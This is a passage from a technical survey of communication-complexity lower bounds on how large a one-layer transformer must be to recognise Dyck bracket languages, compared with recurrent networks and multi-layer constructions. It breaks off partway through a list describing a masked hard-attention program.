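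Peng and colleagues applied the idea to questions such as "what is the profession of John's mother?" The prompt lists n people's mothers and n people's professions, and the layer has to combine the two lists. Suppose one player, Faye, holds the list of professions. She knows the question is about John but not who his mother is. With n possible professions there are n^n possible lists, so if Faye sends fewer than n log n bits, two different lists must produce the same message. These lists give different professions for at least one person, who might be John's mother.

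For each head, Faye contributes a partial numerator with m coordinates and a partial denominator. The layer must therefore fail on some prompts if H(m + 1)p is less than n log n. In that case, it gets at least a fraction R / (3n log n) of random questions wrong, where R is n log n minus H(m + 1)p. With 1,024 people, four heads, width 64 and 16-bit numbers, this minimum is about 20 per cent.

Peng and colleagues observe that the argument also covers a single list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token, so the difficulty does not come from combining two lists. This is consistent with a construction by Bhattamishra and colleagues, in which one layer of width proportional to log N returns the symbol at any requested position of a string. The question about Einstein ends in a token that does not name him, but the last token in the construction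 is the requested position, so its query can match the key there. The other keys are nearly at right angles to the query and score much lower. If the gap in scores exceeds the natural logarithm of 3N, the requested symbol gets more than three quarters of the attention.

In the Einstein question, the last token is a question mark or the word "born", whichever person the question is about. The layer therefore has to gather information about everybody's birthplace before it can use the name. Bracket strings pose the same difficulty, since the last bracket gives almost no clue to where an error might be.

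*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a bound for induction heads, a pattern common in language models. An induction head finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. After `A B C A`, for example, it outputs `B`. To do this on an input of length n, a single layer needs the product of its width, number of heads and precision to be at least proportional to n. Two layers can do it with a fixed width, a fixed number of heads and a precision proportional to log n.

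The proof uses the INDEX problem, in which Alice holds k bits, Bob holds a position, and Alice sends one message from which Bob must find the bit at that position. Her message needs at least k bits, because a shorter one would be the same for two of her possible strings. To turn this into an induction task, the players alternate their symbols. Bob writes a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before every other bit, and the string ends with another question mark. If Alice holds 101 and Bob wants the second bit, the input is `0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?`. The token after the first question mark is 0, which is Alice's second bit. Since both players know the last token from the start, Alice can compute her part of every head without hearing from Bob.

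In November 2026, Ma and Sojoudi applied this technique to graph search. They proved that one layer needs a product of heads, width and precision at least proportional to the number of edges, even if the task is only to find the one vertex that a given vertex leads to. Their protocol adds no rounding error, because the sum of T fixed-point numbers with p bits each fits exactly into p + ⌈log T⌉ bits.

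### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a state of fixed size, here m numbers of p bits each. It also yields a protocol, but only when one player holds the beginning of the string and the other holds the rest. Alice runs the network on her part and sends Bob the resulting state in a single message of mp bits, and he continues from there. Bhattamishra and colleagues use this protocol to show that a recurrent network needs a width of at least N/p to return the symbol at a requested position, because it must store the whole string until the request arrives.

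The protocol is useless for the odd-even split because the players would have to hand over the state after every symbol. That takes (N − 1)mp bits in total, more than sending the string itself. In 2023, Sanford and colleagues extended the method to networks that read the input a fixed number of times, including bidirectional ones, but the extension still relies on splitting the input into a beginning and an end.

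The two protocols therefore lead to different bounds:

| Task | Recurrent network | One attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Return the symbol at a requested position | width at least N/p | width proportional to log N is enough |
| Decide whether the two halves of a string are equal | size must grow like N | size must grow like N |
| Recognise Dyck-(2, 2) | fixed size is enough | size must grow like N |

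Size here means width times precision, multiplied by the number of heads for attention, ignoring logarithmic factors. Comparing the two halves of a string is hard for both kinds of model because a cut in the middle forces the players to exchange N/2 bits. In Dyck-(2, 2), the same cut requires almost no communication, so a lower bound has to come from a split that separates neighbouring symbols. The simulation of an attention layer works for such a split, unlike that of a recurrent network.

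## Two bracket types nested at most twice

Suppose Alice holds the odd positions of a string of even length N and Bob holds the even ones. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved in 2024 that they must exchange at least N − 1 bits to decide whether the string belongs to Dyck-(2, 2). Flat strings such as `()[]()` give a bound of N/2 bits, so a second level of nesting roughly doubles it. The bound cannot rise much further, because Alice can send all N/2 of her brackets in N bits.

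The proof uses the 2^(N−1) valid strings as a fooling set, which works because each player's half of a valid string determines the other's.

### Each half determines the other

The nesting depth changes by one at every symbol, so it is odd after every odd position. In Dyck-(2, 2) the depth stays between 0 and 2, so it is 1 after every odd position and 0 or 2 after every even position.

Alice can therefore work out what Bob must hold if the string is valid. For each of his symbols, she looks at her own next symbol:

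- If it is a closing bracket, it lowers the depth from 2 to 1, so Bob's symbol must have raised it from 1 to 2. Bob holds an opening bracket of the same type as Alice's closing one.
- If it is an opening bracket, or if the string has ended, Bob's symbol must have lowered the depth from 1 to 0. It closes the only bracket still open, which is Alice's most recent opening bracket.

In `([]())[]`, for example, Alice holds `(`, `]`, `)` and `[`, and she can reconstruct Bob's half as follows:

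| Alice's symbol | Her next symbol | Bob's symbol in between |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | `]` | `[`, to match the `]` |
| `]` | `)` | `(`, to match the `)` |
| `)` | `[` | `)`, to close the first bracket |
| `[` | none | `]`, to close the last bracket |

Bob can reconstruct Alice's half in the same way. Reversing a string and flipping each bracket preserves the nesting and, because N is even, swaps the odd and even positions.

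Swapping the even halves of two different valid strings makes both strings invalid. Either half of a valid string determines the other, so the two strings differ in both halves, and the swap pairs each odd half with the wrong even half. Bhattamishra and colleagues write out only how the odd half determines the even half, but the proof also needs the converse, because swapping would change nothing if two valid strings shared an even half.

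For N = 4 there are eight valid strings:

| String | Alice's half | Bob's half |
|---|---|---|
| `()()` | `(` `(` | `)` `)` |
| `()[]` | `(` `[` | `)` `]` |
| `[]()` | `[` `(` | `]` `)` |
| `[][]` | `[` `[` | `]` `]` |
| `(())` | `(` `)` | `(` `)` |
| `([])` | `(` `]` | `[` `)` |
| `[()]` | `[` `)` | `(` `]` |
| `[[]]` | `[` `]` | `[` `]` |

No half appears twice in either column. Alice's half of `()[]` combined with Bob's half of `([])` gives `([[)`, which is invalid. The opposite combination gives `()]]`, which is also invalid.

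The reconstruction depends on at most two brackets being open at once. If three may be open, Alice's symbols `(`, `(` and `)` fit both `()(())` and `((()))`, so she cannot tell what Bob should hold.

### Counting the valid strings

Bhattamishra and colleagues count the valid strings by cutting each one wherever the nesting depth returns to zero. Each block is an outer pair of brackets around a flat string, which may be empty. For example, `([]())[]` splits into the blocks `([]())` and `[]`.

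Since every block has even length, cuts can fall only after the second symbol, the fourth symbol and so on. That leaves N/2 − 1 possible places, each of which may or may not have a cut, so there are 2^(N/2−1) ways to divide the string into blocks. Once the blocks are fixed, the only remaining choice is the type of each bracket pair. There are N/2 pairs and two types, which gives 2^(N/2) strings for every division. The total is

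2^(N/2−1) × 2^(N/2) = 2^(N−1).

For N = 6 there are four divisions with eight strings each, or 32 strings.

The reconstruction gives the same number more directly. Alice's first symbol must be one of the two opening brackets. Each of her other N/2 − 1 symbols can be any of the four brackets, since some choice of Bob's preceding symbol always makes it fit. That makes 2 × 4^(N/2−1) = 2^(N−1) possible halves, and each belongs to exactly one valid string.

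With a fooling set of this size, Alice and Bob must exchange at least N − 1 bits. Counting the invalid strings raises this lower bound to N, as with equality. N + 1 bits are enough if Alice sends her whole half and Bob replies. The minimum is therefore either N or N + 1 bits.

Under this split, the players are solving the equality problem. Alice works out the half that Bob should hold, and they check whether his half matches it.

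### The resulting size of a layer

Two players can simulate a one-layer transformer with 3mH(p + log N) bits, where m is its width, H its number of heads and p its precision. If the layer recognises Dyck-(2, 2), this simulation must use at least N − 1 bits, so

mH ≥ (N − 1) / (3(p + log N)).

The inequality keeps the same constant under the repaired protocol when the width is at least four. In that case, Bob learns the answer after H(2mp + 4p + 2 log N) + 2 bits, which is less than 3mH(p + log N). The whole exchange, including his one-bit reply, must use at least N bits, so the part before the reply uses at least N − 1.

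The smallest whole number that the inequality allows for width times heads grows as follows:

| Length N | 16-bit numbers | 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,024 | 14 | 9 |
| 16,384 | 183 | 119 |
| 1,048,576 | 9,710 | 6,722 |

At 128 symbols the bound rules out almost no layers. A layer with one head, width 64 and 16-bit numbers is too small to meet it once the input reaches about 5,500 symbols. Between the last two rows, the length grows 64-fold and the required size grows about 53- to 56-fold, so the logarithm in the denominator has little effect.

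### Three bits of memory from left to right

A recurrent network can recognise the same language at any length by storing the three-bit state of the finite automaton. This table gives the new state after each symbol, with a dash for an error:

| Open brackets | read `(` | read `)` | read `[` | read `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | `(` | – | `[` | – |
| `(` | `((` | none | `([` | – |
| `[` | `[(` | – | `[[` | none |
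| `((` | – | `(` | – | – |
| `([` | – | – | – | `(` |
| `[(` | – | `[` | – | – |
| `[[` | – | – | – | `[` |

The network starts with no open brackets and accepts if it ends with none open and has met no error. Bhattamishra and colleagues count only the seven states in the table, not the error state. Earlier researchers built recurrent networks for these languages with the standard sigmoid and ReLU activation functions.

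If Alice holds the beginning of the string and Bob the rest, she only needs to send the same three bits, so the need for N − 1 bits comes entirely from the odd-even split. A single reader has a similar problem when the symbols arrive out of order. In *Out-of-Order Membership in Regular Languages*, Amarilli, Labbe and Paperman (2026) study algorithms that receive the symbols in an arbitrary order, each labelled with its position. They point out that a lower bound on communication between two players also applies to the memory such an algorithm needs, because its memory after the first half of the symbols could serve as a message.

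An algorithm for Dyck-(2, 2) that reads the symbols at all the odd positions first must distinguish all 2^(N−1) sequences of those symbols that can still lead to a valid string, because each needs a different continuation. This takes at least N − 1 bits of memory, whereas three bits are enough if it reads the string from left to right.

### An algebraic proof

Bhattamishra and colleagues also sketch a different proof in one sentence. It would show that the syntactic monoid of Dyck-(2, 2) lies outside the class DA, then apply a theorem from *An algebraic approach to communication complexity* (Raymond, Tesson and Thérien, 1998).

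The syntactic monoid of a language groups strings into classes. Two strings belong to the same class if replacing one with the other inside a longer string never changes whether the longer string is in the language. In Dyck-(2, 2), `()` and `[]` are in the same class. The empty string is in a different one, because inserting `()` into the middle of `(())` gives `((()))`, which nests too deeply. The classes form a monoid because joining two strings defines a multiplication of their classes, and multiplying by the class of the empty string leaves every class unchanged. As Ada (2008) explains in *Non-Deterministic Communication Complexity of Regular Languages*, the monoid is finite exactly when a finite automaton can recognise the language. The monoid of Dyck-(2, 2) has 60 elements.

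The theorem concerns aperiodic monoids, in which repeating a string eventually stops changing its effect. The monoid of Dyck-(2, 2) is aperiodic, since no string changes its effect after the third copy. A thesis with the same title as the 1998 paper, *An algebraic approach to communication complexity*, gives three possible costs for two players:

- constant if the monoid is commutative, meaning that the order of symbols does not matter;
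- logarithmic if the monoid is not commutative but belongs to DA;
- linear in all other cases.

Languages in the logarithmic case depend on order only in a limited way. One example is the set of strings over a, b and c in which no a comes after the first b. Alice and Bob tell each other where their first b is, which takes about 2 log N bits. Each then reports whether they hold an a after the earlier of these two positions.

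To test whether a monoid belongs to DA, take any string and repeat it until further copies have no effect. Then insert a piece of the original string between two copies of the result. In DA, this never changes the effect. With ω standing for a sufficient number of repetitions, the condition is

(xyz)^ω y (xyz)^ω = (xyz)^ω.

For Dyck-(2, 2), let x be empty, y be `(` and z be `)`, so that xyz is `()`. Since `()()` has the same effect as `()`, one copy is enough to test the condition. Inserting `(` between two copies gives `()(()`, which leaves a bracket open, whereas `()` is valid. The condition therefore fails, so the monoid is not in DA and the theorem gives a linear bound.

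### The missing empty positions

This argument must be flawed, because it uses only one bracket type and would work just as well for Dyck-(1, 1), whose strings are `()`, `()()`, `()()()` and so on. That language is trivial under the odd-even split, since Alice can report in one bit whether all her symbols are opening brackets, and Bob can report in one bit whether all his are closing brackets.

The theorem is about a slightly different game, in which players may leave positions empty. Tesson and Thérien define the game this way in *Bridges between Algebraic Automata Theory and Complexity Theory* and explain that their classification applies to languages with a neutral letter, a symbol that has no effect wherever it appears. Amarilli and colleagues stress that the results depend on this assumption. Their example is the language of Dyck-(1, 1), with its brackets written as a and b, which needs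 only constant memory when there is no neutral letter.

Empty positions make the language hard because they let the players encode disjointness, the problem of deciding whether two sets have no common element. In Tesson and Thérien's encoding, each possible element gets four positions. Alice holds the first and third, and Bob holds the second and fourth. A player writes `(` and then `)` if their set contains the element, and otherwise leaves both positions empty. If only one player has the element, the result is `()`. If both have it, the result is `(())`, which is not in Dyck-(1, 1).

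The odd-even split of Dyck-(2, 2) cannot encode disjointness without empty positions. Alice's half for the empty set would have to form a valid string with several different halves of Bob's, but each half does so with only one. The sketch therefore needs another step before it applies to actual bracket strings.

A different split supplies that step. Let the players take turns filling blocks of two symbols, and put an outer `(` and `)` around the whole string. The block `()` now serves as an empty position, `)[` replaces the opening bracket in Tesson and Thérien's encoding, and `](` replaces the closing one. Between blocks exactly one bracket is open, and its type records whether the encoded string is inside a pair. For a single possible element, the four cases are:

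| Who has the element | Resulting string | In Dyck-(2, 2)? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | `(()()()())` | yes |
| Alice only | `()[()](())` | yes |
| Bob only | `(())[()]()` | yes |
| Both | `()[)[](]()` | no |

With n possible elements, the string has 8n + 2 symbols, and disjointness requires at least n bits. The simulation of an attention layer works for every split, so the size bound again grows like N / (p + log N), but the constant is about eight times worse than in the direct proof.

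In return, the bound also holds for players who use randomness and sometimes make mistakes, because disjointness, unlike equality, stays hard for them. By Yao's minimax principle, for each sufficiently large length there is then a probability distribution over strings of that length on which every layer far below the bound gets at least a fixed fraction of answers wrong. The distribution may consist of specially constructed strings like the ones in the table, so the result does not predict the error rate on randomly generated or natural data.

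## Unlimited nesting: the bound holds even for one bracket type

The theorem by Bhattamishra and colleagues is about Dyck-(2, 2) and doesn't automatically extend to Dyck-2, where any number of brackets may be open at once. A recogniser for Dyck-2 accepts `((()))`, which a recogniser for Dyck-(2, 2) must reject, so neither can be used to recognise the other language. A larger language can also be easier to recognise. For example, the set of all bracket strings contains both languages, and Alice and Bob can recognise it without communicating.

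Dyck-2 is hard too, because a flat string such as `()[]()` is in Dyck-2 exactly when it is in Dyck-(2, 2), and checking such strings amounts to testing equality on N/2 bits. This is about half of the N − 1 bits for Dyck-(2, 2), but a closer look at the original proof recovers the full N − 1 bits for Dyck-2.

### The old fooling set still works

The proof for Dyck-(2, 2) uses the valid strings of that language as a fooling set. If two of them exchange their even halves, both resulting strings nest incorrectly or too deeply. Without a nesting limit, one of the two may be valid. For example, exchanging the even halves of `()(())` and `(())()` gives `((()))`, which belongs to Dyck-2, and `())(()`, which does not. But a fooling set only requires one of the two new strings to be invalid, and at least one always is.

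The nesting depth at any position is the sum of the contributions from Alice's and Bob's brackets up to that point. An exchange only moves Bob's contributions from one string to the other, so the two strings' depths at each position still have the same total. Both original strings have a depth of 1 after every odd position, so the two depths there must still add up to 2 after the exchange. In the example, they are 3 and −1 after the third symbol.

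Suppose both new strings were valid. The nesting depth after an odd position is odd, and in a valid string it cannot be negative, so it would be at least 1 in each string. Since the two depths add up to 2, both would be 1. The new strings would then never have more than two brackets open, so they would belong to Dyck-(2, 2). But in that language each half of a valid string determines the other, so Alice's half cannot form a valid string with two different halves of Bob's.

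This step extends Bhattamishra and colleagues' bound to Dyck-2 without weakening it, so the players must exchange at least N − 1 bits for any nesting limit of at least two. Their paper does not include it.

The argument also works with a single bracket type. Alice's first symbol must then be an opening bracket, and each of her other N/2 − 1 symbols can be of either kind, so Dyck-(1, 2) has 2^(N/2−1) strings of length N. For N = 6 there are four:

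| String | Alice's half | Bob's half |
|---|---|---|
| `()()()` | `(((` | `)))` |
| `()(())` | `(()` | `)()` |
| `(())()` | `()(` | `())` |
| `(()())` | `())` | `(()` |

Of the twelve ways to combine Alice's half from one row with Bob's half from another, only one gives a string in Dyck-1, the `((()))` from before. The four strings therefore form a fooling set for Dyck-1. In general, the players must exchange at least N/2 − 1 bits to recognise Dyck-1. This is nearly the most they could need, because Alice can send her whole half in N/2 bits.

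With the simulation of a one-layer transformer, the two fooling sets give these bounds for width m, H heads and p-bit numbers:

| Language | Bits to exchange | Smallest possible mH |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2, or Dyck-(2, D) with D ≥ 2 | N − 1 | (N − 1) / (3(p + log N)) |
| Dyck-1, or Dyck-(1, D) with D ≥ 2 | N/2 − 1 | (N − 2) / (6(p + log N)) |

A layer with one head, width 64 and 16-bit numbers becomes too small for Dyck-1 at about 11,300 symbols, roughly twice the length at which it becomes too small for Dyck-2.

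The one exception is Dyck-(1, 1), whose strings alternate `(` and `)`. One small layer can recognise it at any length if the precision grows like log N. The position encoding marks each position as odd or even, and the value there is 1 if the bracket is wrong for that position and 0 otherwise. A uniform average of these values is zero only if every bracket is correct. The feed-forward network then needs to check only that the last symbol is a closing bracket, which excludes strings of odd length. With one bracket type, the bound therefore applies as soon as two brackets may be open at once. Allowing deeper or unlimited nesting does not change its order of growth.

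### Disjointness with a single bracket type

Fooling-set arguments apply only to protocols that are correct on every input. Set disjointness, which can be encoded in Dyck-1, remains hard even for protocols that sometimes err.

The encoding is an original, unpublished derivation, but it follows a standard pattern that Ada calls a local rectangular reduction. Each player translates each of their bits into a fixed short sequence of symbols, and the two players' sequences interleave. Ada's version uses elements of a monoid, which may include one that has no effect, whereas here every position must hold a bracket.

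Alice and Bob each have a subset of {1, …, n}. Each person's bit for an element is 1 if their set contains it and 0 otherwise. The string starts with `(`, continues with a block of four symbols for each element, and ends with `)`. Alice fills the first and third places of each block with `(` then `)` if her bit is 0, and with `)` then `(` if it is 1. Bob fills the second and fourth places by the same rule.

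The opening bracket at the front means that every block starts at a nesting depth of 1. The four possible blocks are:

| Alice's bit | Bob's bit | Block | Nesting depth after each symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | `(())` | 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | `())(` | 2, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | `)(()` | 0, 1, 2, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | `))((` | 0, −1, 0, 1 |

In each block, each player writes one opening and one closing bracket, so the nesting depth returns to 1 at the end of the block. The final `)` then brings the depth to zero. The string can therefore be invalid only if the depth falls below zero within some block, which happens only when both sets contain the same element.

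If n = 2 and Alice's set is {1}, her bits are 1 and 0. If Bob's set is {2}, his bits are 0 and 1, and the blocks are `)(()` and `())(`. The whole string is `()(()())()`, which is valid. If Bob's set is also {1}, the blocks are `))((` and `(())`, and the whole string is `())(((()))`, which is invalid because its third symbol has no opening bracket to match.

The extra bracket at the front shifts Alice's symbols to the even positions and Bob's to the odd ones. This is the odd-even split with Alice and Bob swapped. The two outer brackets are the same for every input, so it doesn't matter who holds them.

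The string has N = 4n + 2 symbols and disjointness requires at least n bits, so the players must exchange at least (N − 2)/4 bits. (Adding `()` at the end covers lengths divisible by four.) For exact recognition, this bound is half the one from the fooling set, but the product of width and heads must still grow like N / (p + log N).

No string in this construction, valid or invalid, has more than three brackets open at once. The same encoding therefore works for Dyck-(k, D) with any number of bracket types and any nesting limit of three or more. It also works for Shuffle-k, in which brackets of different types may cross, because a string with only one type of bracket belongs to Shuffle-k exactly when it belongs to Dyck-1.

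Recognising even the simplest Dyck language, Dyck-1, therefore separates one layer from two, since the two-layer recogniser that Yang and colleagues describe keeps a fixed width when the precision grows like log N. One small layer is enough, however, to predict the next symbol in Dyck-1.

### Exact and approximate recognition

The players can test equality with very few bits if they share a source of random bits and may occasionally be wrong. They pick a random set of positions, and each counts the 1s in their own string at those positions. They then compare whether the counts are odd or even, which takes two bits. The parities always match if the strings are equal, and differ half the time if the strings differ anywhere. After twenty rounds, the players miss a difference with a probability of less than one in a million, however long the strings are. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that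 equality still needs only on the order of log N bits without shared randomness.

A small attention layer can use a similar trick on flat strings. The j-th pair of brackets gets a random whole number w_j between 1 and 1,000, stored in the position encodings. An opening square bracket in that pair contributes w_j to a uniform average, a closing one contributes −w_j, and round brackets contribute nothing. If the bracket types match in every pair, the contributions cancel. If some pair is mismatched, they cancel only when its number has one particular value, which has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. So for any distribution of flat strings, some fixed choice of numbers makes the layer right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. The layer needs only one head, scalar values and precision of order log N.

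So the equality argument alone still allows small layers that recognise bracket strings almost perfectly. The disjointness argument rules them out, because disjointness stays hard even for players who may be wrong a third of the time.

Ada quotes a lemma from lecture notes by Ran Raz that makes it possible to write down a hard distribution explicitly. In terms of brackets, each string starts as `(`, followed by n independent blocks, each equally likely to be `(())`, `())(` or `)(()`, and then `)`. This string is always valid. With probability 1/2, one randomly chosen block is then replaced with `))((`, which makes the string invalid.

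A protocol that uses c bits sorts all inputs into at most 2^c groups, and the inputs in each group produce the same messages and get the same answer. By the lemma, for large enough n, a group that contains a fraction p of the valid strings, where p is more than 2^(−n/100), also contains at least a fraction p/100 of the invalid ones. If c is at most n/100 − 10, the groups too small for the lemma together hold less than a thousandth of the valid strings, so players who accept all the valid strings must also accept almost 1 per cent of the invalid ones. Since valid and invalid strings are equally common, the players are wrong on at least about 0.5 per cent of all strings, and rejecting some valid strings would not bring the error below this. The same bound applies to any layer that the players can simulate with c bits.

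The guarantee applies only to very long strings. For a layer with one head, width 64 and 16-bit numbers, the simulation formula 3mH(p + log N) gives about 7,200 bits, so n must be about 720,000 and the string about 2.9 million symbols long. The lemma does not show that shorter strings from the same distribution are hard for such a layer, though they may well be.

The error can be far higher than 0.5 per cent, because for large n there are distributions on which layers far enough below the bound do little better than guessing. Suppose instead that small protocols could keep the error below 49 per cent on every distribution. By Yao's minimax principle, one randomised protocol would then do so on every input, and a majority vote over enough repetitions would bring its error below a third. The number of repetitions does not depend on n, so the total communication would still be too small to solve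 disjointness.

### Cutting the string in one place

All of these bounds for Dyck-1 depend on giving neighbouring symbols to different players. If Alice holds the first half of the string and Bob the second, she only has to check that the count of open brackets never drops below zero in her half and send him the final count, which takes about log N bits.

With two bracket types, a cut in the middle is harder for exact protocols but not for approximate ones. Magniez, Mathieu and Nayak (2009), in *Recognizing well-parenthesized expressions in the streaming model*, point out that once both players have removed the pairs they can match themselves, they are left with an equality problem. Alice has a list of open brackets, Bob has a list of closing ones, and the lists must mirror each other. The two splits compare as follows, in orders of growth:

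| Language and requirement | Cut in the middle | Odd-even split |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1, always right | log N | N |
| Dyck-1, occasional errors | at most log N | N |
| Dyck-2, always right | N | N |
| Dyck-2, occasional errors | at most log N | N |

The cut in the middle is the natural split for a streaming algorithm, which reads the string from left to right with limited memory. Such an algorithm can use much less memory if it is allowed to make mistakes. Jain and Nayak (2010) state in *The space complexity of recognizing well-parenthesized expressions in the streaming model* that a deterministic algorithm making T passes over a Dyck-2 string needs memory at least proportional to N/T. For randomised algorithms, they prove a lower bound proportional to √N / T. A two-player argument cannot give a bound of this size, because two players can solve their equality problem with too little communication,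 so the proof splits the string among many players.

Magniez and colleagues had already found a one-pass algorithm that uses memory of order √N log N, close to this limit. For a string of a million symbols, a stack may have to hold half a million brackets. Their algorithm instead reads the string in blocks of √N symbols, here 1,000, and replaces the brackets still open at the end of each block with a single number.

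To compute this number, the algorithm first picks a random α. For each opening round bracket, it adds α raised to the nesting depth, and for the closing round bracket at the same level, it subtracts the same power, all modulo a large prime. Square brackets don't change the number. If every round bracket in the block is matched with another round bracket, the number returns to zero. If a square bracket closes a round one, a term remains, and the total is zero only for an unlucky choice of α. The algorithm therefore never rejects a valid string and very rarely accepts an invalid one. If it may also read the string a second time from right to left, memory of order (log N)² is enough.

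Allowing errors gives a single attention layer no comparable advantage. On the disjointness strings, its size must still grow like N / log N when the precision grows like log N. This holds even though the strings contain only one bracket type and a left-to-right reader could check them with a counter that never exceeds three.

A result from October 2026 also concerns unlimited nesting, but it uses a cut in only one place and gives a much smaller bound. It is for the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) model, which measures how much information must pass from the beginning of an input to the rest. The input may be cut anywhere. The part after the cut receives an a-bit summary, computed from the prefix alone, and up to b individual symbols of the prefix. An attention function selects these symbols by evaluating each prefix symbol separately, using only that symbol, its position and everything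 after the cut. The model puts no other limit on computation.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* proves that recognising a Dyck language without a nesting limit, with any number of bracket types, requires

a + log₂(b + 1) > log₂ N − 4

for all inputs of length up to N. For about a million symbols (2^20), the left side must exceed 16. A model that passes on no individual symbols then needs a summary of at least 17 bits, and one that passes on 255 symbols needs at least 9.

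The proof is easiest to follow when b is zero. Among any 2^a + 1 prefixes that end with different numbers of open brackets, two must have the same summary, since there are only 2^a summaries. The model then gives the same answer when either prefix is followed by a suffix that closes exactly the first one's open brackets, although only one of the two strings is valid. If the model may also pass on b symbols, the prefixes must be chosen more carefully. Because the attention function scores each symbol separately, a limited number of positions can be fixed so that each suffix can receive the same symbols from every prefix. The remaining positions can still vary to give different numbers of open brackets.

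For Dyck-1, cutting the string in one place can give a bound of at most order log N, because checking the suffix requires only the number of brackets left open by the prefix. At 2^20 symbols, the odd-even split requires at least 524,287 bits. In the BAPO model, any fixed nesting limit makes the language easy, because the summary can hold the state of a finite automaton, but one attention layer already needs linear size when the limit is two.

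BAPO has no counterpart to the number of layers, so it cannot distinguish one layer from two, and no theorem connects it formally to transformers. The two-layer recogniser for Dyck-1 can meet BAPO's requirement because the network's precision grows like log N, which lets a few of its numbers carry the count of open brackets across any cut.

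## Cancelling matched pairs, one layer for each level of nesting

To check `([()])[]` by hand, one can cross out every adjacent matching pair, which leaves `([])`, and repeat until no brackets remain. Yao and colleagues turned this procedure into a transformer that recognises Dyck-(k, D). Its first D layers cancel pairs, and one more layer checks that nothing is left. All the layers use hard attention, so each head reads only the position with the highest score.

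### How a layer finds and cancels pairs

A start token precedes the string and an end token follows it. At each position i of the n tokens, the network stores five things:

- the bracket's type, as a binary code of about log₂ k bits, with a separate code for the start and end tokens;
- an openness bit, which is 1 for opening brackets and the start token and 0 for closing brackets and the end token;
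- the position, as the number i/n;
- a match bit, which becomes 1 when the bracket finds its partner;
- an error bit, which becomes 1 when the bracket meets one of the wrong type.

In each of the first D layers, one head copies the position's own vector, a left head reads the nearest unmatched token on the left, and a right head reads the nearest one on the right. The left head scores only earlier positions, giving position j a score of j/n minus its match bit. Unmatched tokens have positive scores that rise with j, while matched ones have scores of zero or less, so the nearest unmatched token has the highest score. The right head scores only later positions, using 1 − j/n minus the match bit.

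The feed-forward network then compares each unmatched bracket with whichever of these two tokens is on the side where its partner must be, which is the right for an opening bracket and the left for a closing one. If the token faces the other way, the network sets the match bit to 1 when the types are the same and the error bit to 1 when they differ. If both face the same way, nothing changes, because other brackets between the bracket and its partner may still have to cancel.

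For `([()])[]`, the match bits develop as follows:

| After layer | `(` | `[` | `(` | `)` | `]` | `)` | `[` | `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In layer 2, for example, the first `]` is the sixth of ten tokens. Its left head gives the five tokens before it the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5. The third token, `[`, has the highest score, so the two brackets match.

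The last layer checks that every bracket has a match and no error. Each position's score is the error bit plus 1 minus the match bit, and its value is the pair (error bit, match bit). If every bracket passes, all scores are 0 and the end token reads (0, 1), whichever position it attends to. Otherwise some position scores at least 1, and the end token reads a different pair and rejects the string.

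Changing the fifth bracket gives `([()))[]`, which contains a type error. Layer 1 cancels the same two pairs as before. In layer 2, the `[` meets a `)`, so both get an error bit and stay unmatched. They now stand between the outer round brackets, which therefore never find each other. After layer 3 the state is:

| | `(` | `[` | `(` | `)` | `)` | `)` | `[` | `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
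| Match bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Error bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score in layer 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The end token attends to one of the two positions that score 2, reads (1, 0) and rejects.

The published formulas need two small corrections. First, the update must skip brackets that already have a match. Otherwise, in layer 2 on the valid string `([])`, the matched `[` would attend to the outer `)` and set its error bit. Second, when the nesting depth reaches D, the start and end tokens are still unmatched after layer D, so the last layer would wrongly reject the string. The feed-forward network in layer D can fix this by setting both tokens' match bits to 1.

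The network enforces the nesting limit D without counting. Layer d cancels the last pair in a correctly nested string of depth d, so if d is greater than D, some brackets are still unmatched when the last layer runs.

### Comparing at every position at once

A single layer must grow almost in proportion to N even to recognise flat strings such as `()[]()`. The construction with D = 1 handles them in two layers. The first layer compares all N brackets with their neighbours at once and leaves a few bits at each position. In the second, one head at the end token checks whether any comparison failed. A single layer has no earlier step in which to make these comparisons.

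The size of a single hard-attention layer must also grow almost as fast as N, so the improvement does not come from hard attention. Alice and Bob can simulate such a layer even more easily than a soft one, because for each head they just exchange their highest score, its position and the value there. Yao and colleagues also adapt their construction to soft attention by multiplying the scores by a factor. This factor has to grow slightly faster than n, because the scores of neighbouring positions differ by only 1/n.

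### A precision bound that turned out to be false

Storing i/n takes about log₂ n bits. Yao and colleagues incorrectly stated, as Theorem 4.3, that no hard-attention network can recognise Dyck-(k, 2) if its precision grows more slowly than log n.

Its proof starts from the fact that low precision allows only a few different vectors in each layer, so each head has a short ranking of the vectors it could attend to. The proof fixes a small number of brackets, in correctly nested blocks, so that every head always attends to a fixed position. Each position's output would then depend only on its own symbol. Repeating this for every layer would fix at most 1 per cent of the string, and the network could not detect errors in the rest.

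The argument fails for a head that reads the symbol just before its own position, which it can do by scoring all earlier positions equally and breaking the tie in favour of the rightmost. At most positions, such a head still reads a symbol that the proof has not fixed. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, point out that the theorem contradicts their results. They report that Binghui Peng, a co-author of the theorem, agrees that the central lemma is false.

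Yang and colleagues cancel pairs without storing positions at all. Masks tell each head which side to search, and the rule for ties selects the nearest unmatched bracket. Their program for Dyck-(1, 2) works in three steps, which translate into D + 1 = 3 layers:

1. Mark every `(` with a `)` directly after it, and every `)` with a `(` directly before it.
2. Ignoring the marked brackets, check that the next bracket after each remaining `(` is a `)`, and that the last one before each remaining `)` is a `(`.
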